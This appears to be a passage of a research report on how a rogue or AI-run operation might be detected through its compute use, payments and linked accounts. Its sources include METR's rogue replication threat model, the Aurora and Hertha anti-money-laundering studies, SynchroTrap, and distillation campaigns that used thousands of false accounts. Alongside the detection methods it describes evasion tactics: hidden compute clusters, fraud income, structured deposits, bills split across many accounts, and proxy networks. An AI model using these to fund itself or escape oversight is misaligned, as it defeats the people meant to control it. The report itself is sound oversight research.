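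In their model, inference has no steady rhythm because a server adds and removes requests as customers arrive. Training therefore stands out, but an AI workforce runs on inference, which the method is meant to ignore as background activity. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the agents' machines were running inference, as the machines behind any lawful chatbot do.

Such a classifier could still help detect inference where it isn't expected. A provider might find a language model running on a machine that the customer described as a video renderer, or on a company server that nobody should be using for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to produce a comprehensive framework for governing inference, and warns that training and inference may become harder to separate.

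The closest precedent is the search for covert cryptocurrency mining, in which someone uses another party's machines to earn digital money. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processors' performance counters to recognise mining. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners might avoid recognition by restricting their work, but would then earn less. Mining is well suited to detection because it repeats a narrow kind of calculation that most cloud customers have no reason to run. Inference is now a major use of rented AI chips, so recognising it narrows the search much less. The precedent is therefore more relevant to finding stolen machines, where any unauthorised workload matters, than to finding unlawful customers among lawful ones.

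### Identity checks by cloud providers

If usage records cannot show whether a customer is lawful, knowing who the customer is becomes more important. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check customers' identities. The bureau compared the checks to those already required in other industries.

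The rule would have covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. A company selling only access to its own model would probably have fallen outside this definition, because its customers do not choose the software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that covered providers would have had to verify and document who their customers were. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* specifies that these checks were for foreign customers.

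The proposal also contained duties concerning large AI models that foreign customers might train for malicious cyber activity. These duties would have done little to reveal an operation that rents servers to run an existing model. The proposal's identity check would have been more useful, although a false document or a willing front person can defeat a check of names and papers alone.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the Commerce Department's proposal to two presidential orders: Executive Order 13984, from 2021, on malicious use of American cloud services, and Executive Order 14110, from 2023, on AI. President Trump rescinded the second order in January 2025, but that did not by itself withdraw the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on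 a copy collected in March 2025. Unless the department has since issued a final rule, the proposal places no general obligation on American cloud providers to identify their customers. Many providers check payment details for commercial reasons, but those checks do not necessarily establish who controls the machines.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In the 2024 forum debate, Ngo thought it would be relatively easy to stop rogue agents from paying for compute, but Greenblatt and Wijk doubted it. That November, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in which Wijk, Josh Clymer and Beth Barnes argued the doubters' position more fully.

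METR looked for a decisive obstacle to a large population of AI agents with no operator and found none. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Shell companies could probably pass basic identity checks. Agents might also buy gaming chips from shops. METR estimated that these chips made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference.

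METR used 10,000 H100 equivalents as a benchmark for scale. One equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a leading NVIDIA chip at the time. METR thought that agents could spread their chips among hidden clusters, and that it would be impractical for authorities to locate most of these clusters if the agents competently used known anonymity methods. Conversations with experts informed this judgement, but nobody tested it by searching for such clusters. METR's staff disagreed about how important the threat was.

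H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 H100s cost about $240 million a year, which would consume much or all of the fraud income METR imagined. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites rent increases during 2026 of 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s.

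But the same number of agents can now run on far fewer chips. At the benchmark's rate of 1.4 agents per H200, 10,000 H200s support 14,000 agents. An H100 has less memory, so it would probably support no more agents than an H200. About 240 GB300 chips can run those 14,000 agents, for roughly $20 million a year at Nebius's B300 price. They would draw about half a megawatt, compared with 11 megawatts for the H200s, with the same allowance for cooling and other equipment in both figures.

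The change strengthens METR's argument about hiding, because a cluster of the same size can run more AI workers. It may also weaken the idea that gaming chips are an easy alternative, since the newest gains depend on many chips sharing memory and data at high speed. 10,000 H100 equivalents no longer corresponds to a particular size of workforce. NVIDIA claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, will have up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at some speeds. Even if the typical gain is much smaller, a threshold based on the number of chips will soon be out of date.

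Which side the evidence now supports depends on the size of the operation. Stopping payments for 17 ordinary rented chips, as Ngo suggested, would require a provider to pick out one modest customer among many others. An operation of 100,000 worker-equivalents needs so many recent chips that suppliers would notice, at least if it bought them together. Neither result tests METR's claim about hundreds of separate clusters, which depends on whether investigators can connect them.

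### The human group's computers and premises

Human workers use compute too, but their machines are a weaker guide to how much they produce. If 1,000 people each use 60 watts for a laptop and screen and need 10 square metres of office space, their equipment draws 60 kilowatts during working hours and their offices cover 10,000 square metres. The AI workforce in the example draws 33 kilowatts around the clock and takes up a quarter of a rack. On older H200s it would draw about 770 kilowatts, and its electricity use would be much easier to notice than the human group's.

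When a human group shares an office, landlords, neighbours, cleaners and delivery drivers can observe it. If everyone works from home, most of those witnesses disappear, and no electricity company can pick out 1,000 extra laptops spread across a city. An AI workforce does not need a shared office, but one cloud company's bill or one model provider's logs may cover the whole workforce, and few outside observers of a human group have comparable records.

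The AI workforce costs much less than a human one. Epoch puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100, so 1,000 engineers working eight hours a day for 21 days would cost $8.4 million to $16.8 million a month. Less skilled workers would cost far less, but even at $1,000 a month each, 1,000 of them would cost about eight times the $121,000 monthly rent for the AI workforce's chips.

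## Money moving in and out of the operation

Someone has to pay for an AI workforce's compute, even though it may cost far less than a human workforce. In a criminal operation, money might arrive as a transfer from a fraud victim, pass through a cryptocurrency exchange and leave as a payment to a cloud provider. The operator may also pay people to open accounts or collect cash. At least one company usually records each payment, and some must report certain payments to the authorities.

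### Who records the payments

| Step | Who records it | What may prompt a report |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Banks or payment firms on both sides; the victim, if there is one | A victim's complaint, or receipts that do not fit the account holder's stated business |
| Conversion between currencies | The exchange; for cryptocurrency, also a public ledger | Large amounts of cash, doubtful identity papers, or funds from an address with known links to crime |
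| Payment for compute | The payer's bank, card company or exchange; the cloud or model provider | A stolen card, a disputed charge, or spending that does not fit the account |
| Payment to human helpers | Banks on both sides | Money that arrives and leaves at once, or large cash withdrawals |

American law requires banks to report suspicious transactions but does not require cloud companies to do so. Ngo's proposal to stop rogue agents from paying for compute would therefore depend on banks finding something wrong with the payer, or on cloud companies choosing to refuse the customer.

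Money mules, who move criminal money for others, give an operation access to bank accounts in real people's names, but they can also inform on it.

### Reporting thresholds and structuring

Financial companies report payments to the authorities in two main ways. One is the threshold report, which depends only on the amount. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations have for decades required US banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must add up the cash transactions from one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

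Banks must use judgement to decide when to file a suspicious-activity report. An American bank must generally file one for transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to split their deposits. Someone with $27,000 in cash could make three deposits of $9,000. If all three reach one bank on the same day, the bank adds them up and files a threshold report. If they arrive on three different days, no threshold report is due, but the bank may file a suspicious-activity report because of the pattern.

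The depositor may also have committed a crime. In 1986 Congress outlawed structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement. The offence applies even when the money is lawful. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, since a shop might deposit $9,000 a day only because it earns that much.

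The rule on adding up deposits and the offence of structuring both address split deposits, but they help only if someone links the deposits. They also matter little to agents that receive and spend money electronically. The 1,000 worker-equivalents in the earlier example could pay their monthly rent of $121,000 by bank transfer without triggering a cash report. Suspicious-activity reporting covers electronic payments, but the bank first has to notice something wrong.

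### Linking payments to one operation

The simplest link between accounts is a shared payment method, such as one card that pays for 40 of them. Anthropic used shared payment methods, among other clues, to connect accounts that were copying its models' abilities.

Accounts with separate cards may still get their money from one source. A shared source is stronger evidence that accounts belong together when few others use it. Thirty accounts that receive money from a wallet with no other payees probably belong together, while two that receive it from a large exchange have little in common, because the exchange may have millions of customers. Similarly, accounts that add funds within seconds of each other every week are more likely to belong together than accounts that all pay on the first of the month, when many honest customers also pay.

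Some of these links are public when the money is cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions between addresses, which work like account numbers without names. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, grouped Bitcoin addresses that seemed to have the same owner. To learn which groups belonged to which businesses, they then bought goods and services from businesses with Bitcoin.

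The main method for grouping addresses is the multi-input heuristic. If one transaction spends money from addresses A and B, the sender needed the keys to both, so one party probably controls them. If a later transaction spends from B and C, all three addresses form a cluster. A single payment that spends from one address in a cluster of 50 and one in a cluster of 30 joins all 80 addresses.

A second method uses change, the unspent part of a payment. Bitcoin wallets often send it to a new address that belongs to the payer, so an investigator who correctly identifies that address can add it to the payer's cluster.

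*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) explains that the multi-input method works so well because users reuse addresses and often combine money from several addresses when they could have avoided it. Some criminals are equally careless. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* (2024) groups 1,396 sites on the dark web, which visitors need special software to reach, into 66 clusters. Twenty-six of the clusters had ten or more sites, but 36 had only one Bitcoin address each, which means their operators ran multiple sites but collected the payments at a single address.

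### How accurate is blockchain clustering?

Both methods produce errors. The multi-input method wrongly groups strangers who combine their payments in one transaction for privacy, and it fails to link addresses that never appear together as inputs. Guessing which address received the change is riskier. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) warns that the change methods then in use could produce many false positives and so exaggerate criminals' income. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) therefore uses only the multi-input method, after filtering out strangers' combined payments. It found 69 clusters with 1,563 addresses from online trading fraud, and 147 clusters with 968 addresses from sextortion emails, which threaten to publish sexual material unless the victim pays.

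For years researchers had little to check such clusters against. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) noted the lack of reliable data on which outputs were really change. Records from criminal services seized by police later provided a partial check. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the findings of Chainalysis, the largest blockchain-tracing company, with records from BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, and fewer than 0.5% of the results were false positives. This suggests that Chainalysis rarely attributed activity to the wrong service but could miss much of a service's activity. The study also compared a second tracing company and found the results difficult to generalise.

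Criminal cryptocurrency addresses can take a long time to identify. Chainalysis first estimated criminal cryptocurrency income for 2023 at $24.2 billion, but *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later. The first estimate was only about 52% of the revised one. Much of the increase came from illicit organisations such as sellers on Huione, a marketplace that also offered laundering services.

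Courts have had to decide whether to trust such evidence. US prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that the court considered the reliability of Chainalysis' Reactor software and admitted the evidence. The ruling let the jury weigh the software's results but did not establish how often the software is wrong. The jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and he was sentenced to 12.5 years, according to L33tz and Baydakova. He appealed, and *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* (Dreid, 2026) reported that the judges seemed undecided at a hearing in May 2026.

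### Project Aurora and pooled monitoring

Payments through ordinary banks are harder to link, because each bank sees only its own customers and the people they deal with. *Project Aurora*, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested how much more banks could detect by combining their records. The hub finished the project's first phase in 2023.

Privacy rules make real payment data hard to share, so the project simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. Each record contained the payer, payee, amount, time, payment method, countries and institutions.

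The project then planted two kinds of money laundering in the data. In layering, money spreads from one account through several layers of others and comes together at the end, with mules keeping a little at each stage. In smurfing, the launderer deposits cash in amounts below the reporting threshold before moving it on. No scheme lasted more than 14 days.

The test compared four machine-learning models with fixed rules like those banks commonly use. One of the models, a graph neural network, learns from the connections among accounts as well as from each account's activity. The project first gave the models the records of one institution at a time, then all records within one country, and finally all records across borders. It later repeated the pooling with encryption and noise added to protect customers' data. It also tried federated learning, in which institutions train a model together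 without sharing their transactions.

| Arrangement | Share of launderers found | Fall in false alarms compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, one institution at a time | Up to 25% | None |
| Machine learning, one institution at a time | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Graph neural network, all records across borders | About 80% | More than 75% |
| Protected records pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
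| Protected records pooled within each country, with federated learning across borders | About 70% | More than 75% |
| Protected records pooled across borders | About 75% | About 80% |
| Federated learning only | Slightly below 70% | About 40% |

The hub's main finding is that pooled monitoring can find up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at separate institutions, but this comparison changes both the detection method and whether monitoring is pooled. Machine learning more than doubled detection, to over 50%, before any pooling. Moving to a cross-border view then raised the best result to about 80%, so pooling added less than 30 percentage points.

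Pooling records did more than federated learning alone to reveal which launderers belonged together. Federated learning made each institution better at finding its own suspicious customers, but it could still miss their connections to launderers elsewhere. When records stayed within each country, the models could not trace a network beyond the border. An operation spread over several banks might therefore lose some accounts without investigators realising that the accounts were related.

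The fall in false alarms may matter as much as the rise in detection. Suppose fixed rules catch 25 of 100 launderers and 95% of their alarms are false (475 false alarms). If pooled monitoring catches 75 launderers and cuts false alarms by 80%, to 95, then about 44% of its alarms are correct, up from 5%.

### A smaller gain in Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, run by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, made a more demanding comparison by using equivalent machine-learning models with and without pooling. Its synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes over a year. About 1% of the accounts took part in crime, and each system flagged the 1% it scored as riskiest.

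In a simulation with eight banks, banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator, which could see activity across all eight banks but knew much less about each customer, found 39%. When banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For kinds of laundering absent from the training data, adding the scores raised the share found from 33% to 41%.

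This gain is much smaller than Aurora's headline suggests. Hertha started with machine learning, covered only one country, and gave the payment operator no names or other account details. The operator's scores helped most with schemes that involved many accounts across several banks, and much less with schemes that had few accounts or mixed payment methods.

Hertha also tested models that looked for unusual accounts without learning from known cases. These found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on known cases. This matters for AI-run operations because investigators have few confirmed examples to train a model on. Searching for unusual accounts instead could produce many false alarms before it found an AI-run operation.

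### What synthetic data leaves out

With synthetic data, researchers know whether each account is laundering money, which real banks can't know for every account. In Aurora and Hertha, the designers added the laundering themselves, so they knew which accounts were involved. They based the schemes on known methods, so a high score shows that a model can find those methods in the simulated payments.

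Aurora assumed that laundering patterns stayed stable, that all institutions used the same format and that no fields were missing. In practice, launderers change their behaviour when banks detect it, and records have gaps and errors. An AI-run operation might also behave unlike any scheme in the data.

More realistic background payments solve only part of this problem. The *Research Note* from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a synthetic data set that the regulator and its partners built from real retail banking data, but they still had to add simulated laundering. The BIS Innovation Hub says that real-world pilots are necessary, and it lists a second phase of Aurora as under way.

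Outside simulations, countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money, according to a 2024 estimate by Europol (the European Union's police agency) cited by the BIS Innovation Hub. Banks reportedly spend more than $200 billion a year to comply with financial-crime rules.

Aurora's 80% is the share of launderers that a model flagged, while Europol's 2% is an estimate of the share of criminal money that authorities recovered. A bank may flag an account after the money has gone, or investigators may lack the time or evidence to act. Europol's estimate also depends on the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can measure directly. Even so, such a low recovery rate gives no reason to assume that an operation's payments will expose it quickly.

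### Payments made by AI agents

Some agents already pay for data, software services and compute themselves. The most widely used system for such payments on a public blockchain is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests something from a website, receives a price and signs a transfer. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital currency whose value follows the US dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

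The blockchain records the wallets, amount and time of a payment, but not whether an AI agent made it or whether it used x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that other transfers authorised in the same way look identical. Researchers therefore rely on lists of known facilitators, and their counts vary with what they include. On Base, the blockchain where most of this research has taken place, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over the 280 days to 23 June 2026, an average of 32 cents each.

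Ling and colleagues point out that many familiar signs of fraud are useless here. Investigators often treat rapid, regular payments of identical small amounts as a sign that a script is producing fake activity, but an honest agent buying data at a fixed price pays in the same pattern. It is also normal for many wallets to share one source of funds, because a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents may fill them all from one account.

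They instead checked whether money ever left a group of related wallets. In 21% of payments it demonstrably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64% took place inside groups linked mainly by a common source of funds. Only 15% reached a recipient outside any group they identified.

In one group, a single funder put either $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of its income back to the funder. Another group was detectable by its timing, because three wallets that had made 27 million payments to themselves all stopped within the same two seconds.

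It took the 112 busiest payers to account for more than half of all payments before the wallets were linked, but only three operators afterward. This is strong evidence that splitting payments among many wallets can fail to hide the connection between the wallets, at least when the operator makes little effort to conceal it. It does not show that the operators were committing crimes, or even that each group of wallets had one owner. Ling and colleagues caution that a wallet company's internal transfers could look the same.

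The sums are also small. The $44.1 million comes to about $4.8 million a month, roughly what 1,000 worker-equivalents would cost at the Claude prices in the earlier example. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) likewise calls the economic value of these payments negligible. A large AI workforce is therefore more likely to pay its main compute bill by card, bank transfer or an ordinary cryptocurrency payment.

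Card companies can label payments from AI agents that enrol with them. In 2025, Mastercard and Visa announced schemes for recognising such agents. But an agent that pays with an ordinary card number may look like the cardholder. Voluntary labels are most likely to identify lawful agents, whose operators have no reason to hide them.

### Compute bills compared with payroll

The AI workforce needs less money than the human one in the earlier comparison, and the money moves in fewer, more concentrated payments. Paying 1,000 human workers $1,000 a month each takes 1,000 separate payments totaling $1 million, while the AI workforce can run on a single payment of $121,000.

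This helps an investigator who already suspects the operation. A single request to the provider may get its records, whereas tracing a payroll could involve many banks. Closing one account might also stop all the work.

Finding the operation may be harder. Payments from one account to 1,000 people create a pattern across many banks, and Hertha's pooled analysis worked best on schemes of that kind. Monthly payments to a well-known cloud company create no such pattern, and many honest businesses make them. If the operator divides the bill equally among 200 cells, each cell's share is only $605, although small cells would also pay for capacity they do not use. The operator would then have to fund 200 separate accounts, which could create new links among them.

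An AI-run operation's profits may attract more attention than its compute bill. Suppose a human fraud group and an AI-run one each take in $2 million a month. The human group pays half of this to its workers, who spend it in their own names, and has $1 million left for its leaders and other expenses. The AI-run group has almost $1.9 million left after paying for compute, and its few directors have to move or hide that money. An operation with no human director might have fewer reasons to withdraw its profits and could spend them on more compute.

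Neither Aurora nor Hertha tested whether compute bills are easier to spot than payrolls. Hertha left out business accounts and payments between businesses, so it could not have simulated a company paying its cloud provider. *Signals in the Noise* suggests using unusual bills and purchases of compute to support other kinds of monitoring, but its framework has not been validated against real incidents. It is plausible that fewer, more concentrated payments make an AI-run operation easier to detect, but none of these sources has data to confirm it.

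## Account creation and the linking of accounts

Splitting a compute bill among 200 accounts requires opening them, and each sign-up creates records that may link the accounts. The best evidence on how well splitting works comes from cases in which companies were accused of using thousands of false accounts to copy rival AI models. People directed those campaigns, but a large AI-run operation disguised as many small customers would face the same problem.

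### What a sign-up reveals

A provider usually learns several things about a new customer before the customer has used the service.

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rough location, internet provider, other accounts at the same address | A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address |
| Device and browser | A combination of settings and software versions that few machines share | A company's identical laptops may look like one machine |
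| Email address | The email service, and patterns in how the customer chose the name | Honest and dishonest customers use the same free services |
| Phone number | Country, phone company, earlier use on other accounts | Families share numbers, and phone companies reassign them |
| Payment method | A name, a bank, other accounts that use the same card | A stolen card points to the wrong person |
| Timing | Sign-ups that arrive together, or an account that reaches its usage limit at once | A new office may register all its staff in one morning |

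As with shared sources of money, a detail that two accounts share is stronger evidence of a link when few other customers share it. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, counted the users who logged in to Facebook from each network address on one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000, so sharing one of those addresses is almost no evidence that two accounts are linked.

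Operators can also buy substitutes for most of these details. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections. Each account could then look like a different household, but the accounts may still have a supplier in common.

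Some operators avoid sign-up by taking over other people's accounts. When Facebook's security team reviewed a sample of accounts that had promoted malicious apps, it found that attackers had taken over 42.9% through malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. Another 28.6% were fake from the start. A perfect check at sign-up would have missed about two-thirds of the sample. Model providers have the same problem with stolen keys, the passwords that programs use to send requests to a model, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to a real customer with a history of legitimate use.

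### Linking accounts through what they share

The simplest linking method connects any two accounts that share something rare, then chains the pairs into groups, as investigators do with Bitcoin addresses. Two accounts may share a card, and one of them may share a device with a third. Long chains can reveal a large operation from a few carelessly run accounts. But if one of the accounts belongs to an honest customer whose card someone stole, the chain wrongly groups that customer with the thief's other accounts.

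Once a provider has grouped related accounts, it can judge them together. A single fake account may have a believable name and profile, so Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) developed a model for LinkedIn that classifies a whole cluster of sign-ups as malicious or legitimate. The model uses statistics on the names, email addresses and employers that the users typed in. For instance, an email address consisting of a surname followed by four digits is unremarkable on its own, but if 60 members who registered from one IP address on the same day all follow that pattern, a program probably created the accounts.

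Another approach is to examine the connections that accounts make after they open. On a social network, fake accounts created in bulk tend to have many friendships with one another and few with real people. SybilRank, which Facebook has used for research on fake accounts, ranks users by how well they connect to legitimate ones, so isolated groups end up at the bottom.

Cao and colleagues checked where SybilRank ranked malicious accounts that they had found by other means. About 40% of the accounts involved in suspicious logins were at the very bottom, compared with about 15% for the other kinds of activity. A noticeable share ranked in the middle or near the top. Captured accounts keep their owners' real friends, and a patient operator can build connections for fake accounts.

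AI agents may make that patience easier to sustain. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that agents working for an Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. Followers are weaker evidence of trust than friends, but a method that treats links to real people as a sign of honesty would have rated those accounts as somewhat more likely to be honest.

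### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

Accounts with separate cards, devices and friends may still act together because one operator directs them. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap to find such groups and ran it at Facebook and Instagram for more than ten months, starting in 2013. It works in six steps:

1. The system separates different activities, such as logins and photo uploads, because a fake account may misbehave in only one of them.
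2. It reduces each action to three facts: the user, the time, and a "constraint", meaning something the attacker cannot cheaply vary. For logins this is the network address. For likes it is the page that receives them.
3. It counts two users' actions as a match if they have the same constraint and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
4. It calculates how similar the two users were over a longer period, such as a week.
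5. It connects every pair of users whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then collects all users joined by an unbroken chain of connections into a cluster.
6. It discards small clusters and treats the large ones as malicious. Facebook's security team set the cut-off at 200 accounts, because almost every user in the clusters above that size turned out to be malicious.

The similarity in step 4 is the Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap:

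similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

Suppose account A uploads 20 photos from one address in a week, account B uploads 25 from the same address, and 18 of A's uploads match B's in time. The similarity is 18 / (20 + 25 − 18), or 0.67. Two strangers in the same office might match once or twice by chance, for a similarity below 0.05.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. The daily rate in the table is the number of actions for each campaign type, divided by its number of accounts and by 31 days. The last column shows the share of sampled accounts that Facebook's security team confirmed as malicious.

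| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Actions | Actions per account per day | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 16 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 4 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 0.8 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 13 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 2 | 100% |

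The daily rates are low enough to pass for an ordinary user's. Facebook already had systems that looked for sudden changes in a single account's activity, but about 88% of the accounts SynchroTrap found had escaped them or belonged to activities that no earlier system covered. Splitting the activity across accounts had evaded per-unit detection, which judges each account by its own behaviour, but it failed once Facebook compared the accounts with one another.

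The 99% figure is the share of flagged accounts that SynchroTrap identified correctly. Nobody knows how many accounts it missed, and it was designed to ignore small groups. Facebook also didn't always remove flagged accounts. It asked their users to solve a puzzle or answer a text message, and SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of users twice, in some cases because someone had passed the challenge and resumed the abuse.

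Attackers could try to escape detection by spreading their actions over more time or more targets. Cao and colleagues derived a limit on how many accounts can act on one target without their actions overlapping too much. If a period contains *w* matching windows, the number of accounts is less than C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half of the windows. For one week of one-hour windows, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far more than anyone could own. The true maximum may be much lower, but calculating it is an unsolved mathematical problem. In practice, the protection comes from the extra time or targets that attackers need to spread out their actions.

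Cao and colleagues thought attackers' accounts acted in sync partly because machines and human labour are expensive, and partly because the attackers' customers set deadlines. AI agents reduce the labour cost of managing many accounts separately, but they still need machines to run on and don't remove the deadlines.

### What model providers look for now

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published a warning to AI companies titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for. Some concern a single account, such as use around the clock without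 idle periods, or a new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum. Others, such as coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts, require comparing accounts.

Round-the-clock use is a good sign that no individual is typing the requests. But lawful companies also run AI agents overnight, so this sign is more useful for personal subscriptions than for business accounts. A personal subscription with the traffic of a whole company breaks the provider's terms whatever its purpose.

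Anthropic uses metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities. It tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and then act against everything that organisation uses, rather than banning the accounts one by one. When it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve, it can require the customer to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail.

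Identity checks usually come at the start, as in the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which would have had cloud companies check every foreign customer. Anthropic can instead ask for identification only from accounts that already look suspicious, which makes honest customers less likely to have to prove who they are.

### The distillation campaigns as a test of splitting

Distillation trains one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company that wanted millions of Claude's answers would therefore need many accounts that appeared to belong to other people.

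In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts produced an average of about 670 exchanges each in total.

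Anthropic's description suggests that the companies bought access to most of these accounts from proxy networks, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In September Anthropic reported further campaigns in enough detail to calculate how thinly some operators had spread their work. The table also includes an earlier count for Alibaba, from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported the letter's figures.

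| Campaign | Exchanges | False accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning Claude's reasoning for use in training | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, according to the June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
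| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

These are averages of rounded numbers, and the accounts may have differed greatly from one another. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during the same ten days. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, the rate was about 1,100 a day per account instead of 280. The Moonshot figure may understate each account's activity, because proxy accounts also carry other customers' requests.

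An account with 860 exchanges a day sends a request every 100 seconds around the clock, which would stand out among individual subscribers. An account with six a day looks like it belongs to someone who asks a few questions. A limit low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts by volume would also catch many ordinary customers. Anthropic still connected all five sets of accounts to the companies behind them, so its evidence must have come from something other than usage volume.

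### What gave the accounts away

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronised patterns, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to balance the load among them. Investigators used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, and Anthropic says this variety made it harder to recognise them as one operation, but the metadata on their requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

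Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the timing of its requests with MiniMax's public plans for new products. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. One customer switching models the next day is normal, but when many supposedly unrelated customers switch together, it suggests that one person made the decision.

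Alibaba's accounts were linked most obviously. Its software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this fixed prompt let Anthropic attribute the activity to a single effort. Separate emails, cards and home connections did little to hide the link once thousands of accounts were sending the same text.

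Distillation is unusually easy to recognise from repeated prompts, because training a model takes a huge number of similar answers on a few subjects. An operation whose agents do varied work would have less reason to repeat a prompt, although copies of one agent may still resemble each other in wording and timing. Moonshot's relay also carried varied content, because it secretly forwarded requests that customers had written for its Kimi model and showed them Claude's replies. Anthropic describes only in outline how it traces such traffic, so outsiders cannot tell which clue was decisive.

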